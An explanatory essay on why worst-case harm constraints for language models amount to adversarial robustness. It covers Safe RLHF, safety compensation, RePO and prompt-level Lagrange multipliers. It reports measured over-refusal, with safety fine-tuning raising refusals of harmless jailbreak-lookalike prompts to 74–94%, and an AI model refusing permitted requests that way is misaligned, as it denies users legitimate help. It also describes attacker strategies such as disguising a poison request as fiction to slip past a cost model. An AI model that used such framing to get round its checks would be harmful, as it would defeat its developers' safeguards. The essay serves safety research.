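# Why worst-case harm constraints over open-ended prompts reduce to adversarial robustness

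## What is a harm constraint, and which prompts does it cover?

A harm constraint is a limit on how harmful a language model's responses may be. Developers impose it while fine-tuning the model (training it further after its initial training on large amounts of text) to be as helpful as possible. The setup comes from constrained optimisation, which maximises one quantity while keeping another under a cap.

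How much protection a harm constraint gives depends on the prompts it covers. A cap on average harm over some collection of prompts is a fairly modest demand, but a cap that holds for every prompt anyone could write is a severe one, because a single input that gets dangerous help out of the model breaks it, and many people look for such inputs. These inputs are usually called jailbreaks, and searching for them on the developer's behalf is usually called red-teaming. Some people conclude that testing on sampled prompts cannot verify the severe version, and that fine-tuning under a harm constraint certifies nothing beyond what red-teamers have already covered. Judging either conclusion requires an exact statement of the constraint.

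### Prompts, policies and two scores

A prompt, x, is the text that goes into the model, and a response, y, is the text that comes out. The model builds a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities that depend on all the text so far, so the same prompt can produce different responses. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) gives the standard notation. X is the set of all possible prompts, Y is the set of all possible responses, and a policy π assigns to each prompt in X a probability distribution over Y, so that π(y|x) is the probability of response y given prompt x. The model therefore has a distribution of responses to any string, whether or not the developers trained on it.

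The standard way to shape that policy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers, which gives a reference policy. Then people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second network, the reward model, learns a score r(x, y) that reproduces their choices. Developers usually assume that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For instance, a response that scores two points higher has an 88% chance of being preferred. Finally, the model responds to prompts from a distribution D, in practice a long list of collected prompts, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the reference policy keeps the model from producing degenerate text that happens to score well.

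However, a single score for "what people prefer" combines helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full, well-organised answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used this example to motivate splitting the score in two. Crowdworkers ranked each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled every response safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories such as hate speech and financial crime. The helpfulness rankings trained the reward model, while the harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, c(x, y), which should score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below zero.

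With those two scores, the Safe RLHF problem is:

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

Here E is the average over prompts x from D and responses y from π(·|x), and the threshold τ is the largest average cost the developers will accept. To enforce the limit, the method trains the model on the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ ≥ 0 is a Lagrange multiplier. It raises λ while the average cost is above τ and lowers λ while the average is below, so the penalty for harm grows while the policy exceeds the limit.

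Dai and colleagues ran this three times on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, with thresholds of 0, −3 and −3. According to the crowdworkers' labels, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. These figures cover only prompts that the researchers designed for the 14 categories, prompts from public datasets, and a tenth of the prompts that red-teaming had turned up. From the second round on, researchers attacked the current model and added the successful attacks to the training prompts, so D grew only by attacks they had thought of.

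*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still formulates the problem with a limit of τ on the average cost, and most newer methods start from this formulation.

The cost model only estimates harm, and sometimes does so poorly. It classified 95.62% of test responses correctly in the first round and about 85% in the later rounds. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that it reacted to keywords. It marked a refusal to help break into government databases as unsafe, apparently because the refusal contained words like "dangerous" and "unethical". Even a perfect cost model would not determine which prompts the limit covers.

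### Three constraints

Dai and colleagues first required c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every response the model might give to every prompt in D. They replaced this with a constraint on the average because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that all potential responses are safe. Du and colleagues make the same change for much the same reason. Pandit and colleagues use the word "certifiable" in their title, but they also enforce safety only in expectation, arguing that anything stricter leads to "brittle max-violation optimization".

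To compare the possible limits it helps to have one number for each prompt. Let g(x), the harm at prompt x, be the average cost of the model's responses to x. (One can also let g(x) be the probability that the response is harmful. The ordering below comes out the same.) There are then three constraints, which differ only in the prompts they cover:

- **Expectation constraint:** E[g(x)] ≤ τ, averaging over x from D.
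- **Per-prompt constraint on the data:** g(x) ≤ τ for every x in D.
- **Worst-case constraint:** sup g(x) ≤ τ, where the supremum (least upper bound) runs over every x in X.

Each is at least as strict as the one above it, because

average of g over D ≤ maximum of g over D ≤ supremum of g over X.

The left-hand inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. The right-hand one holds because D is part of X, and adding prompts to a set cannot lower the supremum. So a policy that meets the worst-case constraint also meets the other two, and a policy that meets the per-prompt constraint on the data also meets the expectation constraint.

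Neither implication holds in reverse. A model can behave perfectly on all of D and still give a harmful answer, with g(x) > τ, to a single string x outside D. We call x a violating prompt. The expectation constraint and the per-prompt constraint on the data still hold, because neither involves x, but the worst-case constraint fails.

X is vastly larger than D. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) reports that one common release of the Safe RLHF data has roughly 27,000 training entries. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion possible two-token prompts. Most of those are gibberish, but the number of sensible prompts also becomes enormous at paragraph length.

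### Safety compensation

The gap between the expectation constraint and the per-prompt constraint on the data is the easier one to study, because both concern prompts that researchers have in hand. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, show it with a dataset of just two prompts. The model's response to one has cost −10. Its response to the other has cost 5. With the threshold at zero,

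(−10 + 5) / 2 = −2.5 ≤ 0,

so the model passes, although one of its two responses is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation": the negative costs of safe responses pay for the positive costs of unsafe ones.

The −10 causes the problem. A cost model learns from rankings as well as from safe/unsafe labels, so some safe responses score much lower than others. In the average, the extra distance below zero offsets the positive scores of unsafe responses. This offset doesn't seem to correspond to anything in the world, since refusing one person very firmly does nothing to reduce the harm of helping someone else make a weapon.

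A model can satisfy a limit on average cost even when most of its responses are unsafe. Suppose a fraction p of prompts get unsafe responses with cost 5 and the rest get responses with cost −10. The average cost is 5p − 10(1 − p), which meets a threshold of zero as long as p ≤ 2/3, so up to two thirds of the responses could be unsafe. Dai and colleagues tightened the threshold to −3 after their first round, but that only lowers the limit on p to 7/15, or about 47%.

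Let g(x) be the probability of a harmful response. Because g can't be negative, no prompt can cancel out harm on another, and a cap on the average limits the share of prompts with a high probability of harm. By Markov's inequality, if the average of g is at most τ, the share of prompts with g(x) ≥ t is at most τ/t. With average harm capped at 1%, at most 2% of prompts can have a 50% or greater chance of producing harm. For ordinary users whose prompts resemble D, this guarantee may be most of what matters. But it doesn't identify the prompts in that 2%, and someone who wants a harmful answer will look for them.

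The averaging also happens across responses to a single prompt. If the model answers a prompt with a cost of −10 half the time and 5 the other half, then g(x) = −2.5 and the prompt passes even the per-prompt constraint on the data. Dai and colleagues' original constraint, which Peng and colleagues returned to, prevents this by capping the cost of every response. If g(x) is the probability of harm and τ is zero, capping g(x) is equivalent to capping every response.

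Real models showed signs of compensation before anyone named it. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 with the limit on average cost set to zero, then tested it on 2,000 prompts with five responses to each. The setting they picked as best had an average cost of −0.58, just inside the limit, with a spread of ±16.70. If that spread is a standard deviation and the costs are even roughly bell-shaped, nearly half the responses had costs above zero, which counts as unsafe. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the variation to an objective that focuses more on expected cost than on variance.

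### What happens when the credit goes away

Peng and colleagues' method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), prevents safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones. It replaces each cost c with max(c, 0), so every safe response counts as zero, and requires the average of these clipped costs to be zero. Because clipped costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if all of them are zero, leaving aside events of probability zero. The requirement is therefore equivalent to capping the cost of every response to every prompt in D at zero. In the two-prompt example, the clipped average is (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, so the model correctly fails.

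During training, RePO sorts each batch of responses into safe and unsafe. It trains the model for helpfulness on all of them and adds a penalty for the unsafe ones. The penalty's weight can rise up to a ceiling but never falls.

The training record is the more telling of the experiment's two parts. Peng and colleagues built three sets of training prompts, on which Alpaca-7B's initial average cost was above zero, close to zero, or below zero. Even where the average started below zero, nearly half the responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF made no further progress on safety there, as one would expect, because it monitors only the average cost, which was already within the limit. By the end of training, about a third of each batch of 128 responses was still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with a handful under RePO. The researchers repeated the runs with five random seeds.

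The other part compares finished models. It uses Alpaca-7B and the smaller Llama3.2-3B, with training prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, which Dai and colleagues released. The comparison includes Safe RLHF and SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in sequence, directly on preference pairs and without reinforcement learning. The cost model scored responses to the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts. As a check, Peng and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade responses to 100 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and 418 from four other safety test sets.

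| Starting model | Method | Change in average reward | Average cost | Safe outputs, by cost model | Safe outputs, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | none | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
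| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF reduced the average cost to −12.50, well below the limit of zero, but 9.42% of outputs were still unsafe. RePO's average was only slightly lower, at −13.85, but its unsafe share was less than half as large, at 3.92%. The compensation is clearer on Llama3.2-3B, where Safe RLHF's average cost was −6.92 but almost a quarter of the outputs were unsafe. RePO's greater safety didn't reduce helpfulness, at least as the reward model measures it.

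The same cost model was used to train the policies and to grade their outputs, so a policy that had learned to exploit the cost model's mistakes would look safer than it was. GPT-4o's grades partly address this concern. RePO is well ahead on both models under those grades, but all the safety rates are far lower, with RePO's Alpaca-7B at 72.03%. Most of the prompts were also different, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the stricter judge and how much from the less familiar questions.

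The Alpaca-7B comparison isn't a clean test of clipping either. For Safe RLHF, Peng and colleagues used the model that Dai and colleagues had released after their first round, which was trained with different settings. The batch records come from runs where both methods started from the same point, so they are better evidence that the average itself was the problem. Together, the results are good evidence that compensation happens in practice and that clipping reduces it a lot.

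### "Every prompt" means every prompt in D

Peng and colleagues call a model "critically safe" on data D if every response it gives to the prompts in D has a cost of at most zero. In the terms above, this is the per-prompt constraint on the data, with the stricter cap on single responses added. They describe it as a constraint on every prompt, but it is narrower than the worst-case constraint because it covers only the prompts in D.

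Related work also applies its constraints only to prompts from D. Kim and colleagues reject the average and return to the hard constraint, under which unsafe responses must have probability zero, but their formula applies it to prompts from D. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object that a limit on expected cost gives no guarantee about worst-case or tail outcomes. They instead compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference policy, using prompts from D for both.

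RePO can penalise an unsafe response because the response appeared in a training batch and the cost model scored it. Prompts outside D never appear in a batch, so they add nothing to the average, clipped or unclipped. Training on D may well make the model safer on those prompts too, since models do generalise, but the constraint doesn't require it. Even on held-out prompts from the same dataset, which nobody had chosen to elicit unsafe responses, RePO's Alpaca-7B gave an unsafe response about 4% of the time.

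## Why is a worst-case constraint the same condition as having no jailbreak?

The worst-case constraint drops D and applies the limit to every prompt in X, so it requires sup g(x) ≤ τ. A model meets this constraint exactly when it has no jailbreak, if "jailbreak" means any prompt in X that produces harm above τ. A limit on every prompt needs a different kind of penalty from the one in Safe RLHF.

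### The equivalence

Suppose that sup g(x) ≤ τ. The supremum is an upper bound on g, so every prompt x has g(x) ≤ τ, and there is no violating prompt. For the other direction, suppose that no prompt has g(x) above τ. Then τ is an upper bound on g, and the supremum, being the least upper bound, can't exceed it. So

sup g(x) ≤ τ exactly when no x in X has g(x) > τ.

A single violating prompt is a counterexample to the constraint. For someone who wants harmful output, it is also a working jailbreak.

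Checking the constraint therefore means searching for the prompt with the largest g(x), which is also what an attacker does. *Characterizing and Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs against Jailbreak Attacks* (2024) formalises jailbreaking as an optimisation over token sequences of any length, in which the attacker wants the prompt whose responses are most likely to count as harmful. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) describes an attacker who needs one prompt that elicits an unsafe response and a defender who needs a system that never gives one. A defence's success rate against any one attack is an upper bound on its real strength, since another attack may succeed more often. Similarly, g(x) for each prompt tried is a lower bound on the supremum, and trying more prompts can raise the largest bound found but not lower it.

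This is adversarial robustness, which means behaving correctly on inputs that an opponent chooses to cause failure. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) treats both attacks on image classifiers and jailbreaks of language models as problems of adversarial robustness.

Some people use "jailbreak" more narrowly. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) distinguishes a seed prompt, a plain hazardous request, from an attack prompt, which disguises the request through role-play, encoding or some other technique. Its jailbreak evaluation measures how much worse a model behaves on attack prompts than on seed prompts. A model that helps with every plain request has no safe behaviour to lose, so it could do well on that measure while violating the worst-case constraint. The constraint is equivalent to having no jailbreak only if "jailbreak" covers both plain and disguised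 requests. This broader meaning also includes attacks spread over several turns, because x is then the whole conversation so far.

The proof above works for any fixed cost model c(x, y), but "no violating prompt" matches the ordinary idea of "no jailbreak" only if c gives a dangerous response a high score however the attacker phrased the request. Suppose someone asks for a poison recipe as a scene in a novel. If c scores the answer as harmless fiction, g(x) stays below τ even though the attacker has the recipe. This can happen because c scores the response against the prompt that the attacker actually sent. In *Characterizing and Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs against Jailbreak Attacks*, the evaluator instead compares the response with the attacker's original request. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* avoids the difficulty by considering only outputs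 that are harmful whatever the prompt was.

### Establishing that one prompt violates the limit

A model can give different responses to the same prompt, so one refusal doesn't show that g(x) is low. Harmful responses may still have a good deal of probability. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) makes this point using the total probability of all harmful continuations up to a set length, which is essentially g(x).

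*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) represents those paths as a tree. Each branch is a choice of next token, each leaf is a complete output, and a leaf's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path. The tree is far too large to compute g(x) by summing over all of it, but adding up the probabilities of the harmful leaves in any part of it gives a lower bound. If a search finds two disjoint sets of harmful outputs with probabilities 0.03 and 0.04, then g(x) is at least 0.07, which proves a violation when τ is 0.05. A lower bound can't prove that a prompt complies, because the unexplored part of the tree might contain more harmful outputs.

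### An example with three prompts

Suppose X contains three prompts. A is an everyday question, B is a borderline one, and C is a jailbreak that almost nobody types. Let g(x) be the probability of a harmful response to prompt x, and τ be 0.05.

| Prompt | Weight under D | Harm g(x) | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.0999 | 0.01 | 0.000999 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.6 | 0.00006 |

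The contributions add up to about 0.002, which is well below the limit, so the expectation constraint holds. The worst-case constraint fails because harm at C is twelve times the limit.

Prompt C accounts for only about 3% of the average. If the model answered C harmfully every time, the average would rise only from 0.00196 to 0.0020. But an attacker who knows C already gets a harmful response 60% of the time, and has a 94% chance of getting at least one in three attempts.

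A developer could try to prevent this by lowering the threshold on the average to 0.001904, which is what the average would be if harm at C fell to 0.05 and harm at the other prompts stayed the same. That threshold could work, but nobody would choose it without already knowing about C.

Capping the share of bad prompts doesn't solve the problem either. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) limits the fraction of safety examples on which fine-tuning makes the model worse by more than a set amount. A similar cap on the share of prompts with g(x) above 0.05 would catch C only if the cap were below 0.01%, which is C's weight under D.

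In this example C is in D, so the per-prompt constraint on the data also fails, but it would hold if C had weight zero.

### A price on every prompt

Let R(π) be the average reward of policy π over prompts from D. The problem with a worst-case constraint is then:

maximise R(π) subject to g(x) ≤ τ for every x in X

Only the harm limit has changed. Helpfulness is still an average over D, which makes sense if D resembles what ordinary users ask. The problem is now a semi-infinite program, because it has finitely many unknowns (the network's weights) and infinitely many constraints, one for each prompt.

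Safe RLHF has one constraint, on the average, so its multiplier λ acts as a single price on harm. Here every prompt needs its own price m(x) ≥ 0, and the penalised objective is

R(π) − Σ m(x) · (g(x) − τ), summing over every x in X.

If X is infinite, the multipliers form a measure, which assigns a weight to each set of prompts, and an integral replaces the sum.

Now let λ be the total of all the prices. If λ is finite and above zero, dividing every price by it gives weights ν(x) = m(x)/λ that add up to one. So ν is a probability distribution over prompts, and since m(x) = λν(x), the penalised objective becomes

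R(π) − λ · (average of g over ν − τ).

The multiplier thus has two parts, a number λ that determines how heavily harm counts overall and a distribution ν that determines which prompts it counts on. Fixing ν = D gives the Lagrangian that Dai and colleagues used, in which training adjusts only λ.

In the worst-case problem, an opponent chooses λ and ν to make the objective as small as possible. If the policy has no violating prompt, the average of g is at most τ under every ν, so the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, and the objective equals R(π). If there is a violating prompt, the opponent puts all of ν on it and raises λ without limit, which drives the objective to minus infinity. A developer who maximises against this opponent therefore chooses the most helpful policy that has no violating prompt.

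The same reasoning gives another way to state the constraint. An average of g can't exceed its supremum, and a distribution with all its weight on x has average g(x). So

supremum over all ν of (average of g over ν) = sup g(x).

Meeting the worst-case constraint amounts to meeting the expectation constraint under every possible prompt distribution, including the one that an attacker would choose.

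In the three-prompt example with ν = D, the average of g is well below 0.05, so λ goes to zero and the model keeps its 0.6 harm at C. To solve the worst-case version, suppose that answering any prompt earns one point more reward than refusing it, that refusals are harmless, and that the model can choose how often to refuse each prompt. It should then always answer A and B, and answer C one time in twelve, which lowers the harm at C to 0.6/12 = 0.05. Raising the limit at C by a small ε would let the model answer C more often by ε/0.6, which would raise average reward by 0.0001ε/0.6. The Lagrange multiplier at C is therefore 0.0001/0.6, or about 0.00017, and the multipliers at A and B are zero. This means ν puts all its weight on C, which has only one ten-thousandth of the weight under D.

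The best policy in this example loses less than 0.01% of the available reward because the model can distinguish C from A and B and treat it differently, which is often hard for real models.

### Prices on rare prompts

*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) develops the theory of Lagrange multipliers for constraints that must hold at each data point. It shows that the optimal multiplier at a point measures how much the objective could improve if the constraint were relaxed there. If that multiplier is large relative to the point's probability under the data distribution, the point lies in a region that strongly affects the solution but is rarely sampled.

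Their simplest example is to find the number θ closest to 1, subject to θ ≤ x for every x between 0 and 1. The constraint is tightest at x = 0, so the answer is θ = 0, and the multiplier has all its mass on that point. A learner that sees only samples of x will set θ to the smallest value it has seen. If x is uniformly distributed, the error in the objective shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the number of samples N grows. If values near zero are rare enough, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/log N, so squaring the number of samples only halves it.

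The main formulation in *Everywhere Learning* requires its constraints to hold with probability one over the data distribution. The opponent can reweight the data but can't add a prompt that has probability zero under that distribution. An appendix extends the theory to Lagrange multipliers concentrated on single points, which is closer to the jailbreak case.

In the argument above, the developer chose a policy and the opponent responded. Practical methods update the two in turn, and the result can depend on who effectively moves last. Under mild conditions, the order wouldn't matter if π could assign any probabilities to responses, because R and g would then be linear in π. This argument fails for real policies because they come from neural networks. Boero and colleagues bound the resulting gap between the two orders by how well the networks can approximate mixtures of one another. The equivalence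 between the worst-case constraint and the absence of violating prompts still holds, because it doesn't depend on how the model is trained.

### The theorem for perturbed images

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, proved a closely related result for classifiers. In their setting an image x has a correct label y, and an opponent may add any perturbation δ from a permitted set Δ. For instance, Δ might allow each pixel to change by up to 8/255 of its range. The classifier f has weights θ, and ℓ measures its error. Adversarial training solves

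minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ].

The derivation first introduces a cap t(x, y) on the error for each image. Minimising the average worst error is equivalent to minimising the average cap, subject to ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ≤ t(x, y) for almost every permitted δ. As at the start of this section, this holds because a maximum is at or below a cap exactly when every value is.

There is now one constraint for each perturbation of each image, and each constraint has a price. The caps are free to take any value, so the Lagrangian falls to minus infinity unless the prices for each image add up to that image's probability density. Dividing by the density leaves a probability distribution λ(δ | x, y) over perturbations. Proposition 3.1 is the result: under a mild condition on the size of the loss, adversarial training is equivalent to

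minimise over θ, against the worst choice of λ: E[ average of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) over δ drawn from λ ].

The opponent who picked a perturbation now picks a distribution over perturbations, just as the opponent above picks ν. The only difference is that the total weight on the constraints is fixed in adversarial training, because the caps adjust, while in the harm problem this total, λ, is free to vary because the developer has fixed τ.

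Older training methods correspond to an opponent who can't choose λ. For example, if λ is a fixed Gaussian distribution, the problem becomes ordinary training on noisy images. Constrained fine-tuning with ν = D has the same structure. Robey and colleagues call fixed choices of λ sub-optimal, and their experiments show how far average and worst-case performance can diverge. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, an ordinarily trained classifier was right on 94.0% of clean images and 0.01% of attacked ones. Their method, at its most robust setting, was right on 51.7% of images under the same attack, but its accuracy on clean images fell to 82.1%.

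Proposition 3.1 allows only distributions with a density, a restriction that matters for prompts. Such distributions spread their probability over a region and can't concentrate it on a single perturbation, so the optimal one doesn't identify the worst perturbation. When the squared loss has a finite average, Robey and colleagues give a formula for the optimal distribution. It covers every perturbation whose loss is above some cut-off and weights each in proportion to the excess. As the cut-off rises towards the maximum loss, the distribution narrows around the worst perturbation. This is good enough for images, because perturbations close to the worst one are nearly as bad.

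Strings of text don't have this property. Any distribution over strings consists of weights on individual strings, and changing one token could take g(x) from 0.6 to almost zero, so an opponent who wants the worst case has to put weight on the violating prompts themselves. Proposition 3.1 is therefore a close analogue but doesn't prove the result for prompts. The proof for prompts is simpler. An average can't exceed a supremum, and a distribution may put all its weight on one string.

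### Why the threshold has to be above zero

If g(x) is the probability of a harmful response, no model can meet a threshold of τ = 0 with ordinary sampling. A language model gives each token a score z and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, as *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) describes. Softmax makes each token's probability proportional to e^z, which is never zero. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every string of finite length has some chance of appearing. If any possible response to x is harmful, then g(x) > 0.

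Training also encourages models to hedge by leaving a little probability on every word. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) points out that a model's training loss approaches infinity as the probability it gave to a word that did appear approaches zero.

These probabilities can be extremely small. If each token of a 100-token harmful answer has a one-in-a-million chance, the whole answer has probability 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, which any realistic τ would allow. But the point does affect constraints that cap the cost of every response at zero, such as the one Peng and colleagues aim for. A model that uses plain sampling can approach that cap but never quite reach it.

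*Mission Impossible* (2024) also defines jailbreaking by a threshold on the probability of harmful output. It argues that this threshold, τ, should be very small, because an attacker whose prompt succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average to get one harmful response. At τ = 0.05, a prompt exactly at the limit takes 20 attempts on average and has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14. A model can therefore meet the constraint and still produce a harmful response for an attacker who keeps trying. If τ were one in a million, the attacker would need about a million attempts. "No jailbreak" here always means that no prompt produces harmful output with probability above τ.

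The rule that τ must be positive has an exception, because many systems use truncation sampling, which sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero before drawing one. A common version, top-p sampling, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of the prompt "My name", after which the older model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96. With p = 0.95, no other word can follow. Likewise, if each word of a refusal has probability 0.96 given the words before it, the model will always refuse and g(x) is exactly zero. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely token, g(x) can only be zero or one, so every threshold from zero up to but not including one gives the same constraint.

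The sampling method then counts as part of the policy, and the guarantee holds only while the developer controls sampling. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can turn truncation off.

### Is there a worst prompt?

Every real model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Even with a modest window of 4,096 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, that number has more than 18,000 digits. A finite set of numbers has a largest member, so some prompt attains the supremum. The semi-infinite program is therefore strictly speaking a finite one, though far too large to write out.

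If prompts could be arbitrarily long, there might be no worst prompt. For example, in a sequence of ever longer prompts, the nth might have harm 0.05 × (1 − 1/n). Harm then approaches 0.05 without reaching it, so the supremum is 0.05. The constraint holds at τ = 0.05, as it should, because no prompt's harm exceeds 0.05. The equivalence would fail if the constraint required the supremum to be strictly less than τ, because the constraint would then be violated even though no prompt's harm reaches 0.05.

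The theorems above also cover only "almost every" point, so they allow exceptions on any set of points with probability zero. These exceptions matter little for an infinite set of images when the loss is continuous, but they can be decisive for prompts, because a jailbreak that D never produces has probability zero under D. If D gives every prompt a positive probability, "almost every prompt under D" means every prompt. A language model that generates prompts by plain sampling would give a positive probability to every prompt up to its maximum length. Even then, developers train on a finite sample from D, which leaves out nearly all prompts.

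### The model that always refuses

A policy that responds to every prompt with the same harmless refusal satisfies the worst-case constraint without any search or proof. Its harm is zero on every prompt, so sup g(x) = 0 and there are no jailbreaks. A softmax network can't refuse with probability 1, but it can come close enough to satisfy the constraint for any reasonable positive τ.

Two theoretical results depend on this policy. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) models safety training as a game in which an attacker sends a prompt and a defender responds. It assumes that every prompt has some safe fallback response, such as a refusal. At equilibrium, the defender responds as well as possible to each prompt, so none of the responses it might give is unsafe, because a refusal would have scored higher. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language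 Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar theorem by contradiction. If the defender might respond unsafely to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time. The defender would then do better by refusing everything, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium.

The always-refusing policy also limits how high the prices can go. Boero and colleagues show that if some policy meets every constraint with room to spare, an optimal set of prices exists and its total is finite. In the terms used here,

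λ ≤ (best penalised value − R(always refuse)) / τ,

where the best penalised value is what the developer can achieve once the opponent has set the prices as low as possible for them. In the three-prompt example the bound is 0.9999/0.05, or about 20, and the actual total is only 0.00017. At τ = 0 there is no room to spare, and the bound disappears.

So safety alone is easy, but it is hard to stay helpful as well. Both game-based methods had to stop the defender from refusing everything. Wen and colleagues penalise it for refusing harmless requests, and Liu, Jiang and colleagues have the attacker disguise both harmless and harmful requests, so that always refusing loses the game.

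Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured how strong the pull towards refusal can be. They estimated g(x) for each candidate prompt by how often the model's responses to it were harmful, then fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring prompts, paired with its own safe responses. In effect, they moved ν away from D and towards the prompts that led to the most harm, although only within the pool they had collected.

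On WildJailbreak, a public collection of adversarial prompts, the attack success rate fell from 11.5% to between 1% and 3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 20.1% to the same range for a 3-billion-parameter one. But the models' refusal rate on harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. When Gupta and colleagues mixed in an equal number of such harmless prompts during training, refusals of them fell to 30–51% on the larger model and 52–72% on the smaller, and attack success rose by 2 to 6 percentage points. Unlike the idealised model in the three-prompt example, these models couldn't reliably tell dangerous prompts from their harmless lookalikes, so reducing harm on the dangerous prompts meant refusing more of the harmless ones.

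## How does this differ from adversarial robustness in image classifiers?

Researchers often treat jailbreaks as the language-model form of adversarial examples, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) does. Most of what people know about adversarial examples comes from image classifiers, where the attacker usually has much less freedom than someone typing a prompt. Some harm from language models also involves no attacker, or no single harmful response. These differences affect whether a worst-case harm constraint is exactly a demand for adversarial robustness or only approximately one.

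### The classical problem

The image problem from Robey and colleagues' theorem starts with a clean picture x, say a photo of a cat, and allows the attacker only a small change δ. A person looking at the result still sees a cat, so the correct label y stays the same, and the attacker wins if the classifier f gives any other answer. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers followed rules of this kind. The usual score is

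E[1 if f(x + δ*) ≠ y, and 0 otherwise],

where δ* is the most damaging permitted change that the attacker can find, and the average runs over pictures from the data distribution.

Robust accuracy is an average over pictures, each scored after the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. The attacker can't choose which pictures are tested, so a classifier can fail on a few and still score well. Someone attacking a language model chooses the entire input, and the worst-case constraint must hold for every prompt, not just on average.

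Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that even the image problem is still largely unsolved after a decade of work. An attacker can compute how each pixel affects an image classifier's error and adjust the picture accordingly, but Robey points out that this isn't guaranteed to find the worst change. A weak search makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that were later found to be weaker than their inventors had reported.

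The rules also work only if a permitted change never alters the correct label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that this condition can fail. Its attacks use permitted changes to alter what the picture shows, while the classifier provably keeps giving its old answer. The classifier then counts as robust even though its answer is wrong. This problem is marginal for images but much more serious for prompts.

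### What prompts lack

A jailbreak has no clean prompt that the attacker must stay close to. The nearest equivalent is the request the attacker would like to make openly, which *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats as the starting point. The attacker may transform this request in any way, so it determines what counts as success but doesn't limit what the attacker sends.

Gilmer and colleagues had already argued in 2018 that real attackers rarely keep to small changes. They graded attackers by how much freedom they have, and looked for realistic examples of each grade:

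| What the attacker may send | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody can detect | They found no compelling one |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, altered to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera without alerting the guards |
| Any input that carries a certain payload | Spam that still advertises something, or malware that still works |
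| Anything | A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Most of the research fitted the first row best, and jailbreaks belong in the last.

Research on image classifiers has to limit how much an attacker can change the picture, because the right answer depends on the picture. If the attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" is the correct label. Rando and colleagues argue that jailbreaks need no such limit because some outputs should never occur, whatever the input. This explains why nobody has found a natural limit for prompts. Researchers could still study an artificial version, such as attacks that only add a prefix of fixed length. That might well be good science, but an attacker would have no reason to respect the limit.

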